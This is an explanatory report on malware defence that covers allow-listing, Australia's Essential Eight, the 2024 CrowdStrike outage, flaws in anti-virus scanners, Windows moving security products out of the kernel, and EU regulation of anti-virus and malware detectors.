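However, notarisation depends on the scan, which is itself a form of malware detection. In August 2020, the Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle reported that Apple had notarised copies of Shlayer, a common program that installs unwanted advertising software. Apple withdrew the approvals, but newly notarised copies appeared within days.

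Attackers can also steal signing keys. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, included drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. A rule that trusted these publishers would have approved the drivers, but a list of known hashes would not have contained them. Microsoft has found that other attackers obtain their own certificates by posing as legitimate businesses.

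Despite these weaknesses, signing is becoming a more common requirement. In February 2026, Microsoft announced in *Strengthening Windows trust and security through user transparency and consent* that Windows would move towards running only properly signed programs, services and drivers by default. Users and administrators will be able to override this.

### Sandboxing and least privilege

A sandbox can restrict programs in everyday use as well as isolate suspicious files for analysis. Phones do this for every app. Android, for example, runs each app under its own user account, so one app cannot normally read another's files. Apps also need the owner's permission to use the camera or read contacts. A malicious game therefore cannot copy the banking app's data or encrypt everything on the phone, even if every scanner has missed it. It can still misuse whatever the owner lets it access, or display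 a fake login page.

Sandboxes can have flaws of their own. The Pegasus spyware, which governments have used against journalists and activists, took over iPhones by exploiting several flaws in succession. Such attacks are expensive, so a sandbox is much better protection against ordinary criminals than against a well-funded government.

Most traditional Windows programs can access everything that the person running them can. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft tightens Windows security with app transparency and user consent*, Microsoft plans to make Windows work more like phones by asking users before a program gains access to sensitive resources such as files, the camera or the microphone, and before an installer adds other software. These prompts will protect only people who refuse harmful requests, and someone who thinks the program is useful may well agree.

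Least privilege is the broader principle that each person and program should have only the access they need. If an employee can change files in only 20 of a company's 500 shared folders, ransomware running under that employee's account can't encrypt the other 480 unless it gains further access. The principle is also one argument for moving anti-virus out of the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system.

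Administrator accounts need the tightest limits. An attacker who controls one can turn off security software, spread to other computers and change the allow-list. The attacker in the Huntress case had stolen a working login to a server, so allow-listing could not have stopped them from logging in. An account with fewer privileges would have limited what they could do next.

### The Essential Eight in practice

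Australia has the best public record of organisations trying to use these controls. ASD's Essential Eight, first released in 2017, is a set of eight basic security measures:

- application control;
- limits on administrator privileges;
- limits on Microsoft Office macros, which are small programs inside documents;
- removal of unnecessary or risky software features;
- updates for applications;
- updates for operating systems;
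- multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in;
- regular backups.

Anti-virus is not one of the eight, although it appears in ASD's longer list of 37 strategies.

ASD rates each measure from level 0 to level 3. CCP's *Application control*, a summary by a security supplier, sets out what the levels require for allow-listing:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
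| Computers | Workstations | Also internet-facing servers | Also all other servers |
| Locations | User profiles and temporary folders | Everywhere | Everywhere |
| Files | Programs, scripts, installers and libraries | The same | Also drivers |
| Microsoft's blocklists | None | Legitimate programs that attackers can misuse | Also drivers with known flaws |
| Yearly review of rules | No | Yes | Yes |

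Level 1 is much easier to reach than a complete allow-list, because it covers mainly the places where downloads and email attachments end up.

ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports that 48% of the 180 federal government bodies that answered a survey had reached level 2 for application control in 2024–25, compared with 36% a year earlier and 57% the year before that. ASD had made level 2 stricter in November 2023 by moving the yearly review and the first blocklist down from level 3, because attackers were increasingly misusing legitimate tools. The fall from 57% therefore does not mean that agencies had stopped blocking programs.

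Only 22% of the bodies had reached level 2 for all eight measures, although this has been compulsory for the main departments and agencies since July 2022. One obstacle is old technology, which 59% said had affected their work on the Essential Eight. Some measures are also much easier than others, with 81% at level 2 for macros but only 46% for administrator privileges. These figures are self-reported, so they may be too high.

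The survey measures how many government bodies use the controls, but not whether the controls prevented infections. ASD responded to 408 incidents at government bodies in 2024–25 and 406 the year before, while more bodies were using application control. The nearly unchanged total is only weak evidence against the controls, because it covers many kinds of incident and depends on what bodies report. Only 35% of bodies said they reported at least half of their incidents to ASD.

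Claims about effectiveness therefore rest mostly on expert judgement. Sedgewick and colleagues say allow-listing can be much better than conventional anti-virus at stopping unknown malware, but they cite no trial. ASD says the Essential Eight can mitigate most cyberthreats, based on its experience investigating incidents and testing networks. *Cyber Defense as a Complex Adaptive System* (2017) studied allow-listing with a model of a large, hypothetical government agency. The model can help planners compare policies but cannot show how many real infections they would prevent. A convincing study would introduce allow-listing in some offices before others and compare their infection rates.

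Evidence on administrative effort is just as thin. Sedgewick and colleagues say that an organisation needs dedicated staff, as it does for managing anti-virus, but they don't estimate the hours. They add that a system that takes more work may cost less in the long run if it prevents more incidents.

On 15 October 2026, ASD launched ASD Essentials, the successor to its Essential Eight framework. Both remain available during the transition. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) reports that the new framework gives organisations more freedom in how they achieve each security outcome, and rates different areas of the business separately. These changes may help with complaints like the one in the Queensland Government's *Essential Eight guideline* that the old maturity model was not flexible enough. But they also require more judgement from assessors,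 and smaller companies already have trouble finding qualified ones.

### Attacks through approved programs

An allow-list controls which programs run but not what people do with them. Windows comes with powerful administration tools, and an attacker who uses them doesn't need to bring malware. Security specialists call this "living off the land". Microsoft's blocklist blocks some of the riskiest tools, but an organisation cannot block the ones its own administrators need.

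Scripts cause a similar problem. The interpreter that runs them is usually on the allow-list, and it will run any script unless the list covers scripts too. Sedgewick and colleagues note that some products can only permit or block a whole class of scripts. A product that approves scripts individually would have blocked the AI-written script in the Huntress case. It might not have blocked the legitimate file-transfer program the attacker installed next, if the company already used that program.

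Documents can also contain code. At the two companies in the 2019 analysis, attackers used documents more often than ordinary programs, because employees work with documents all day. ASD therefore wants a person other than the author to check each macro before the organisation signs it or puts it in a trusted location. An attacker can also exploit a flaw in an approved program, such as a browser, and run malicious code in its memory. Most allow-listing products check only stored files, so they may not detect this code.

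A compromised supplier can defeat all three kinds of approval rule. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring product from SolarWinds. SolarWinds signed and distributed the updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. A publisher rule would have approved these updates automatically. Hash rules would have helped only if staff had noticed something wrong before approving the new files, but the updates looked genuine. Least privilege offered more protection here, because malware cannot receive its operators' instructions if the server it runs on is blocked from contacting unfamiliar internet addresses.

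Software developers are especially hard to protect because they may create dozens of new programs a day, each with a new hash and no signature. A path rule for their working folder would allow these programs, but also any malware that reaches the folder. The company can instead sign its own programs with an internal key, as Sedgewick and colleagues suggest, or let developers run new code only on a separate machine without access to email or important passwords. The separate machine would also limit the damage from malicious downloads such as the Hades packages.

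### The work left for detection

The main objection to replacing malware detectors with allow-listing is that somebody still has to decide which programs to approve. Allow-listing moves this decision from when a program starts to when somebody asks to add it to the list. Sedgewick and colleagues themselves suggest checking undecided files with an online service like VirusTotal, which scans them with multiple anti-virus engines.

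This is still a large improvement for the defender, because there are far fewer decisions and more time for each. An organisation that considers 500 new programs a year can run each one in a sandbox for ten minutes and use only about 83 hours of computer time. Even a language model that takes half an hour per file would be practical. A false alarm also does less harm, since it delays a new program instead of stopping one that people already rely on.

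This advantage shrinks when staff choose their own software. Microsoft acknowledges that App Control is difficult to use in such organisations and offers to approve programs automatically if its cloud service, the Intelligent Security Graph, rates their reputation as good. A worked example for small businesses by ASD (2022) relies on this service. The business then depends on Microsoft's judgement of each program, much as it does with Microsoft's anti-virus, but a program needs a good rating before it can run, so malware cannot get through merely by being unfamiliar.

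Detection is also necessary after a program has been approved. If an attacker misuses an administration tool or a supplier sends out a malicious update, the allow-list permits it, and unusual behaviour may be the only sign of the attack. For this reason, level 2 of the Essential Eight requires organisations to keep central records of both allowed and blocked programs.

### A server, an office laptop and a home computer

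How much of a computer's protection can come from allow-listing depends on how often its software changes and who can approve the changes.

| | Managed server | Office laptop | Home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software | Rare and planned | Regular, mostly through the IT department | Whenever the owner wants it |
| Practical form of approval | Hash and publisher rules | Publisher rules and a managed installer | Microsoft's or an app store's judgement |
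| Who handles exceptions | Administrators | IT support | Usually nobody |
| Main remaining risks | Misused tools, malicious updates | Documents, scripts, stolen logins | Harmful programs that the owner chooses to run |

The case for replacing malware detectors is strongest for servers. A server may run the same few programs for months, so the list of approved programs is short and almost anything new is suspicious. Monitoring is still necessary, but recognising malware files becomes a secondary defence. Industrial control systems also run few programs, but Sedgewick and colleagues advise careful testing before enforcing the list, because blocking a legitimate program could interrupt a process that must not stop.

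On the office laptop, allow-listing and anti-virus work better together. The IT department can approve most programs in advance, but employees also open documents from strangers, and some need unusual software at short notice. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend that an organisation weigh the security benefit of allow-listing against the disruption. They say an organisation with trained staff and an operating system that includes allow-listing should at least use audit mode.

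They considered allow-listing generally impractical for home computers because nobody manages the list. Windows 11 now has Smart App Control, which lets Microsoft decide which programs can run. CIAOPS's *Existing systems can now enable Windows Smart App Control (and you should)* explains that the feature first monitors which programs the owner uses, without blocking any, to determine whether the computer is suitable. Once it is on, it blocks unknown and untrusted programs, and the owner cannot exempt individual ones.

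This rule protects people from being talked into running malware, but it can also block programs they need. Windows Report's *Windows 11 KB5074105 Removes Major Limitation From Smart App Control* describes how Smart App Control blocked legitimate ASUS software on a handheld games computer, and the only solution was to turn the feature off completely. Until early 2026, owners who did so had to reinstall Windows to turn it back on. They can now turn it back on at any time, but while it is off, they rely on anti-virus to check every new program.

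## Damage caused by security software itself

Security software can do worse harm than blocking a legitimate program, even if its detector resists every evasion attack. Anti-virus has more privileges than almost any other program on a computer, opens strangers' files automatically and receives updates several times a day. A faulty update can crash millions of computers at once, a flaw in the scanner can give an attacker full control of a computer, and a false alarm can remove a file that the computer needs.

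### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update to Falcon, its endpoint detection product, to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Windows computers that received the update crashed, restarted and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but 8.5 million computers crashed, according to Cimpanu's *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (2026). Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, puts the damage at billions of dollars.

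The faulty update contained only data, although Cimpanu describes it as a driver update. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that Falcon receives new detection rules as files, and an interpreter in its kernel driver compares these rules with activity on the computer. CrowdStrike can therefore respond to a new attack without changing the driver. The rules describe suspicious behaviour and are separate from Falcon's machine-learning models, which played no part in the outage.

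The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a class of rules to detect misuse of named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. It caused the crash as follows:

1. The definition of the new class listed 21 values that a rule could check, but the driver supplied only 20.
2. The test rules and the first rules in use accepted anything as the 21st value, so the interpreter never tried to read it.
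3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular 21st value.
4. The program that checks rules before release assumed that the driver supplied 21 values, and it approved the rule.
5. When Windows next reported activity of this kind, the interpreter read past the end of the list of 20 values and into invalid memory.

Windows closes an ordinary program that makes this mistake, but it stops the whole computer when kernel code does, because the error may already have damaged the operating system's own data. Falcon's driver also loads early in startup, to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. Many computers therefore crashed again before they could download a corrected file, and technicians had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, the number of Windows computers running Falcon was back to about 99% of its level before the update.

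CrowdStrike had tested the new class of rules with 12 automated cases, none of which required a particular 21st value. Microsoft's certification process also tests each version of the driver, but only with the rule files that exist at the time. The company made several changes:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| The definition and the driver disagreed about the number of values | The software that builds Falcon now checks the number |
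| The interpreter did not check that a value existed before reading it | It now checks the length of the list first |
| The checking program relied on the wrong number | It now rejects rules that need more values than the driver supplies |
| Tests did not cover every value | Tests now cover each value, and CrowdStrike tests every new rule before release |
| New rules did not go out in stages | They go to a small group first, and customers can choose when to receive them |

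Any of the first four changes would probably have prevented this crash. Staged release would only have limited the damage, but it also helps with mistakes nobody has thought to test for.

### Why scanners attract attackers

A scanner has to open archives, documents, installers and many other kinds of file to look for malware. Each format needs a parser, the code that works out how a file is organised. If a parser handles a malformed file badly, the file can corrupt the scanner's memory and sometimes make it run the attacker's code. This can happen before the user opens anything, because the scanner may open an email attachment before the recipient has seen the message. Akamai explains that endpoint products run with the highest privileges because they need access to sensitive parts of the operating system. A flaw in the scanner can therefore give an attacker control of the whole computer,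 rather than only the user's own access, as a flaw in a picture viewer usually would.

In 2016, Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, reported that Symantec's products unpacked compressed programs inside the Windows kernel, where a malformed file could corrupt the kernel's memory. The team found several serious flaws in Microsoft's scanning engine in 2017 and 2018. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2017), attackers have exploited a flaw from that period in which scanning a crafted file corrupted memory.

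Similar flaws still appear. In May 2026, Microsoft fixed a memory error in the same engine. SentinelOne (2026), a Microsoft competitor, says that a victim only had to receive the file, but K7 Labs' *Microsoft Defender Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) says that the victim had to take several actions. In July, Microsoft (2026) fixed another memory flaw. It rated this flaw critical but knew of no attacks that had used it.

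Attackers have used a Defender flaw called BlueHammer, an access-control weakness that lets someone who already has access to a computer gain higher privileges (NIST, *CVE-2026-33825 Detail*, 2026). Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Warns BlueHammer Flaw Is Now Exploited in Ransomware Attacks* that the attacks began on 10 April 2026, four days before NIST published its record, and that ransomware groups later adopted the method. The higher privileges let attackers turn off security tools and install more malware. Arghire (2026) reports in *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* that in September a researcher released a Defender exploit that gave the same privileges on Windows computers with that month's patches.

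Other products may have just as many flaws that nobody has reported, so these cases do not show that Defender is less secure than its rivals. InfoGuard Labs notes that researchers have published little about attacks on endpoint products. Few vendors run bug bounty programs, and most of those programs exclude the vendor's Windows software.

Vendors can avoid many memory errors by writing parsers in a memory-safe language such as Rust. CrowdStrike's interpreter is written in C++, where programmers usually have to add their own checks that a value exists before the program reads it. Rust normally makes these checks automatically and stops with an error if one fails. The programmer still has to handle that error, because an unhandled error in the kernel can also crash the computer. Memory safety would not have prevented BlueHammer, because the access rules were wrong.

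A vendor can also run the parser in a separate process with very few privileges, so an attacker who takes it over gains little. Microsoft has offered this kind of sandbox for Defender since 2018. Sandboxing is also useful for existing parsers because rewriting all of them could take years.

### False alarms on files that a computer needs

After an update in April 2010, McAfee's anti-virus misidentified a core Windows XP program, svchost.exe, as a virus and quarantined it. Affected computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. In January 2023, a faulty Defender rule deleted program shortcuts from many companies' computers. The programs stayed installed, but employees could no longer find them in the usual places.

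An ordinary false positive rate counts every file equally, so it does not measure this risk. One false alarm in a test of 10,000 benign files gives a rate of 0.01%, whether the file is an obscure game or a part of Windows that every customer has. Vendors therefore need to test updates against all common versions of Windows and widely used programs, and to count how many computers each false alarm would affect.

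A product can also check an allow list of exact hashes before it removes a system file. This is safer than training a model to favour anything that resembles a familiar program, which may be how Cylance's product became easy to evade. Quarantine is better than deletion because it keeps a copy of the file, but the owner can restore that copy easily only if the computer still starts.

### Moving security products out of the kernel

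Two months after the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft met security vendors to discuss how their products could rely less on kernel code. Redmond Channel Partner (2025) reported that a private preview of the resulting Windows endpoint security platform would begin for selected vendors in July 2025. The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026).

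The platform uses a Microsoft kernel component that monitors files, programs and settings, reports events to the security product, and blocks what the product instructs it to block. Because the product runs in user mode, as ordinary programs do, the rest of Windows can keep running if it crashes. In *WESP*, a technical analysis of the platform, DbgMan (2026) found that the kernel component is written in Rust and contains no detection rules of its own.

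Eight vendors have announced products that use the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release theirs by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI plan to follow in the first half of 2027. Microsoft expects to have only a preview version of Defender ready in the first quarter of 2027. Cimpanu describes the move as partial, and CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" its kernel-level protection. Most customers still depend on their vendors' kernel drivers.

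Vendors have objected to giving up all kernel access. ThreatDown's *Microsoft might kick security vendors out of the Windows kernel* warns that less access could make products less effective. In its 2024 analysis, CrowdStrike argued that a kernel driver can see activity across the whole system, block malware before it runs and start early enough to catch malware that loads during startup. It said Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could work without any kernel driver.

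The platform partly addresses the objection about visibility. DbgMan's list of the events that the platform reports includes named-pipe activity, which CrowdStrike's faulty rule examined. If CrowdStrike had run its interpreter in user mode, the same mistake would probably have crashed only Falcon. However, vendors can see only the events that Microsoft chooses to report. A vendor that needs a new kind of event to detect a new attack may have to keep its own driver or wait for Microsoft to add the event.

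Vendors also worry about tampering, because attackers often try to shut down security software first. Windows can run security products as protected processes. Akamai explains that no user can terminate these processes and that unprotected programs cannot access their memory. This makes user-mode products harder to disable, but the kernel enforces the protection, so an attacker who gains control of the kernel may be able to remove it. A vendor's own driver might detect such an attacker, but it would have no higher privileges than the attacker.

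Moving products to user mode does not prevent every outage. A rule that wrongly blocks an essential Windows program could still stop a computer from starting, so Microsoft has added a way to recover when a product or rule disrupts startup. The platform also makes all eight vendors depend on the same Microsoft component, so a fault in it could affect customers of all eight at once.

### Fast updates, staged release and rollback

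Vendors have good reason to update quickly, because new signatures and models protect customers from new malware, and new engine versions fix flaws that attackers could exploit. Microsoft typically updates Defender's malware definitions three times a day and its engine once a month.

But every update can introduce a mistake, and when customers receive it at the same time, their computers can all fail together. Three updates a day add up to about 1,100 a year. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a mass crash, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 10%. An update can also make a detector miss malware it used to catch, as the tests of retrained models showed.

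Staged release limits how many computers one mistake can affect. CrowdStrike now tries new rules on a small group of computers, then on larger and larger groups. It waits between stages and checks for crashes, slow performance and sudden increases in false alarms. If it finds a problem, it withdraws the rule.

The disadvantage is that computers in the later groups go without the new protection while they wait. Suppose an update has probability p of crashing all N computers that receive it, and the first group is small enough to ignore. Staging then prevents about pN crashes on average. If the wait lasts T hours and leads to r extra infections an hour, it costs rT infections. Counting a crash and an infection as equally harmful, staging is worthwhile when

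pN > rT

In a hypothetical case with 10 million computers, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash and a four-hour wait, staging prevents 100 crashes on average, so it is worthwhile if the delay causes fewer than 25 infections an hour. A real vendor would also have to consider that stolen data is harder to recover than a crashed computer. On the other hand, simultaneous crashes do more harm than the same number of separate ones, because hospitals and airlines may stop working at the same time and there are too few technicians to repair everything.

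A vendor can choose a different delay for each kind of update. A new hash for a list of known malware is unlikely to crash anything and can go out almost immediately, once the vendor has checked that it does not belong to a common benign file. A new parser or a new class of rule should get a longer trial. Even then, a trial on a small first group of computers can miss rare problems. If a false alarm affects a program on 1 in 100,000 computers, a random group of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including an affected computer.

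Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, has to work on computers that can no longer start normally. Withdrawing the CrowdStrike file from the company's servers protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had crashed. A safer design keeps the last working version on the computer and returns to it after repeated failed starts. Microsoft has also added quick machine recovery, which lets a computer that cannot start normally download a repair from Microsoft through a recovery system (covered in CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows*).

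### Failing open or failing closed

Sometimes a product cannot reach a verdict because its scanner has crashed, the file is damaged or the cloud service does not respond. A product fails open if it then lets the file run, and fails closed if it blocks it. Defender's cloud check normally fails open, so the file can run if no response arrives before the timeout.

If a product fails open, attackers can exploit this by making its analysis crash or run out of time. Failing closed prevents this but can turn a small fault into an outage. Suppose another CrowdStrike rule, which checks named pipes, requires a value the driver does not supply. If the interpreter skips the rule and reports the error, the customer loses one detection. If it instead blocks all the activity the rule should have checked, every program that uses named pipes may stop working.

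The better response to a scanner failure depends on what the computer does and which file is involved. Blocking an unfamiliar download until the scanner recovers usually does little harm. A file that Windows needs in order to start should normally stay available. A hospital may prefer to keep a bedside computer running without its scanner, while a company may prefer to shut down a server that holds its signing keys.

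A product can often avoid the choice by rolling back to the last working version of its rules, which keeps all but the newest detections. However, an attacker who can force a rollback may be able to bring back an old flaw. The product should therefore refuse versions with known serious flaws and alert an administrator whenever it rolls back.

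## Law, standards and vulnerability reporting

European law will soon require anti-virus vendors to prevent much of the damage described above, including mass crashes from faulty updates and exploitable flaws in scanners. These rules cover the security of the product itself, meaning that attackers cannot take it over, disable it or feed it false updates. A product can meet that standard and still miss disguised malware.

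### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It lists anti-virus as a class I "important" product, along with browsers and password managers. Vendors have had reporting duties since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

A vendor must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The vendor must also report severe security incidents that affect the product.

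From December 2027, products must meet thirteen specific requirements, such as secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and the ability to receive security updates. None of them concerns how much malware an anti-virus product catches. The requirements also apply to a vendor's cloud service if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so they probably cover most cloud scanning.

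The Act also has a general requirement that products have a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks. A lawyer could argue that an anti-virus product fails this requirement if a trivial change to a malicious file lets the file evade detection. That argument counts the safety of the customer's computer as part of the product's own security, but the standard that European experts have drafted for anti-virus is based on a narrower view of product security.

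### The draft standard for anti-virus

The Act sets broad aims, and standards bodies work out the details. If a vendor of a class I product fully applies a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised), it can assess the product itself. Otherwise it has to pay an outside body to do so. Vendors therefore have a strong incentive to follow the standard, although it is voluntary.

The standard for anti-virus is *Cybersecurity requirements for software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software* (2026), from the European standards organisation ETSI. ETSI put version 1.0.0, a draft, to a combined public enquiry and vote from 20 July to 12 October 2026. A vendor can rely on the standard as evidence of compliance only once the EU's Official Journal cites it.

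The draft lists 23 threats and 52 main requirements, and describes how an assessor should check them. Several requirements address problems that have already caused harm:

- the product must examine potentially malicious content in an isolated or restricted environment;
- the components that perform its essential functions need memory-safety protections or an equivalent;
- vendors must check that updates work before full release, using staged release and automatic rollback where technically feasible;
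- if an update fails, the product must return to a version that the vendor has verified.

The first two would limit the damage from a malformed file that attacks the scanner. The third resembles the changes that CrowdStrike made after its outage.

ETSI considers detection only where it affects the product's own security, for example when a scanner opens untrusted files with high privileges. None of the 52 requirements sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false positive rate, or requires a vendor to test its product on disguised malware.

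### Evasion in the draft

Evasion is nevertheless one of the 23 threats. ETSI describes it as malware designed to avoid detection, for instance by changing its own code or by running without a file on disk. The draft matches each threat with the requirements that are supposed to reduce it. These are the six for evasion:

| Requirement | Applies to home computers | Use against a disguised file |
|---|---|---|
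| Protection against tampering | Yes | Makes it harder for malware that is already running to disable the product |
| Role-based access to a shared or remote web console | No | Keeps intruders from changing the settings |
| Checks that signatures, models and other data are authentic | Yes | Keeps attackers from supplying false detection data |
| Logging | Yes | Helps investigators afterwards |
| Alerts when the protection status changes | No | Warns administrators if malware disables the product |
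| Recovery after a crash | Yes | Restores protection if malware crashes the scanner |

These measures are sensible, since malware that gets past a scanner often tries to switch it off. But a product can meet all six requirements and still miss malware. If an attacker pads a malicious file with benign content until the model's score falls below the threshold, the malware runs while the product's data remains authentic, its logs remain intact, nothing crashes and the protection status doesn't change. Regular updates could add a signature for the missed file, but they are covered by a separate requirement outside the six.

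ETSI's own risk scores make this gap more surprising. In the draft, ETSI scores each threat by multiplying its likelihood by its magnitude of harm, both rated from 1 to 5. Evasion scores 1 for a scanner built into another application, such as a chat program, 6 for a home computer, and 16 (4 × 4) for an ordinary company network. Only two other threats score as high for the company network: interception of the product's cloud connection and compromise of the channel that distributes its software.

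The scores decide how strict the requirements are. A product of L and M from 1 to 5 counts as level 1, from 6 to 15 as level 2, and from 16 to 25 as level 3. ETSI averages the levels of all 23 threats, and an average above 2 puts the product in the "high" security profile. For a company network the calculation is

(20 × 2 + 3 × 3) / 23 ≈ 2.13

Without the three threats at level 3, the average would be exactly 2 and the profile would be "medium". The risk of evasion therefore helps trigger stricter requirements, such as support for multi-factor authentication where feasible, but these do not make the detector harder to evade.

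ETSI's approach is defensible, because a legal minimum for detection would need an official collection of malware, which would soon be out of date, and vendors would tune their products to it. Test laboratories already measure detection, though apparently not against adaptive attacks. A standard could avoid fixed targets by making vendors state a threat model, attack their own detectors and record the results, but the draft does not require this either.

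### Learned models, updates and false alarms

Learned models appear in the draft mainly as data that the product must protect. Before using a new detection model, the product must verify that the model is authentic and unaltered, both when it receives the model and when it applies it. An assessor tests this by giving the product tampered data and confirming that the product rejects it, so a genuine model that is easy to evade would pass.

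Vendors must also update the product's code, configuration and detection databases regularly throughout the support period. The assessor triggers or observes at least one update of each kind and checks that it installs correctly. The test does not compare what the product detects before and after the update, so an update that loses earlier detections, as some retrained models did in the experiment by Kozak and colleagues, could pass. Vendors must suspend an update that causes "abnormal behaviour or degradation", but it is unclear from the draft whether lost detections count.

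ETSI's draft largely excludes the part of a vendor's operation that finds and analyses new malware. It covers cloud services that the product directly needs, but not the general systems that vendors use to analyse malware and create signatures. By the same reasoning, it probably also excludes the systems that train the models.

False alarms receive more attention than missed malware. If an operating system update sets off a false alarm, the product must still be able to receive the correction. Users or automatic safeguards must be able to reverse a decision to block a legitimate file. Where technically feasible, products in company networks and more critical settings must also confirm detections with several independent indicators before acting on them.

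This last requirement could make evasion easier, depending on how vendors apply it. Suppose two independent detectors each catch 80% of disguised files. A product that blocks a file when either detector flags it will catch 1 − 0.2² = 96%. If it blocks only files that both flag, it will catch 0.8² = 64%, because an attacker needs to evade just one detector. A vendor could avoid most of this loss by using the second indicator only to check for signs that a file is legitimate, such as a hash on a list of known benign files.

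### The AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. However, most malware detectors are probably not high-risk systems under the Act.

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of its use, for example as a safety component in running critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the law. A malware detector in a power company's control room would therefore normally not count as high-risk under this rule, even if an attack that evaded it could cut off the electricity.

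The second route is through product safety law. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, this route applies only if the AI system is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or is such a product itself, and the product needs a third-party assessment. The list of laws includes those on lifts, medical devices and radio equipment, but not the Cyber Resilience Act, so an outside assessment of an anti-virus product under that Act does not make its models high-risk.

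The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. This part of the change mostly confirms how the European Commission had already interpreted the older wording.

A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. The European Commission's example is an AI system that controls lift doors for efficiency but could injure someone if it malfunctioned. By analogy, a malware detector built into a medical device might qualify if a false alarm could stop the device during treatment. Ordinary anti-virus on a hospital's office computers is much less likely to qualify, because it is not a component of a regulated product.

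One argument for a wider reading of "high-risk" comes from EU law on radio equipment, such as phones and wireless routers. That law includes cybersecurity requirements, and a manufacturer that does not fully apply the relevant standards may need an outside assessment. On this reading, a built-in AI system that protects the device from attack could be high-risk. The Commission's explanatory page has no example from cybersecurity or radio equipment, so it is not evidence for or against this reading.

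The 2026 amendment makes the wider reading harder to defend. A product no longer meets the second condition if it needs an outside assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. The amendment's examples are radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference. Cybersecurity is not among them, but the words "in particular" show that the list is not complete. A router assessed only for the security of its network connection would seem not to meet the condition, unless a successful attack on it could also endanger people.

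For the few detectors that might be high-risk, the amendment delayed the rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act can also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. A vendor could not rely on ETSI's draft alone for this, because it has no requirement on evasion.

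### Whether missed malware is a vulnerability

Much of the Cyber Resilience Act depends on the word "vulnerability", which it defines as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A model that attackers can deceive fits this definition. But the reporting duty would be unworkable if every missed file counted as a vulnerability. Microsoft blocks 4.5 million new malware files a day. If it missed one file for every thousand it blocked, it could have to send the authorities about 4,500 early warnings a day.

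The duty to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities would also cause a problem if evasion attacks counted as vulnerabilities. Researchers have published such attacks on most kinds of detector, so vendors could hardly sell anti-virus at all. ETSI's draft avoids this by separating security updates from updates to signatures or other detection rules. Security updates repair vulnerabilities in the product and have deadlines based on severity, while vendors choose their own schedule for rule updates. This implies that when a scanner misses malware, the cause is usually a gap in its rules rather than a vulnerability in the product.

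Reporting practice has been less consistent. In 2019 the CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that helps researchers and vendors handle reports of flaws, treated the Cylance bypass as a vulnerability and numbered it VU#489481. The flaw was in one company's product, which the company could change. In March 2020 the centre published a much broader note, VU#425163, on a weakness in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. The centre attributed the weakness to the method, so no single vendor could fix it with an update.

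CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, includes some that allow evasion. In 2012 it gained dozens of entries for anti-virus products whose parsers misread malformed files, which let malware inside those files escape detection. A weakness in a learned model can rarely be traced to a specific mistake like these. Many large vendors also assign CVE numbers for their own products, so the company that would have to fix a flaw is often the first to decide whether it qualifies.

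Whether an evasion method has a CVE number may soon have legal effects. Under ETSI's draft, an assessor searches public databases, including CVE, for known vulnerabilities in each component of the product. The assessor would find an evasion method with a CVE number, which might delay the product's release, but would probably miss an equally effective method without one.

Researchers who regard evasion as a vulnerability can argue that customers buy anti-virus to stop malware, so a reliable way past it defeats the product's main purpose. Public identifiers would let customers see whether a vendor had fixed the problem. Without them, a vendor can fix the model without telling customers, or leave it unfixed. Researchers also have little financial reason to report evasions, since few vendors pay outsiders for reporting flaws in their Windows software.

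Vendors can reply that a missed file breaks no security boundary, because the malware runs with the rights the user already had, as it would on a computer without anti-virus. Cohen's theorem also implies that some errors are unavoidable, so a list of misses would never end. Publishing each miss could show criminals which malware still works.

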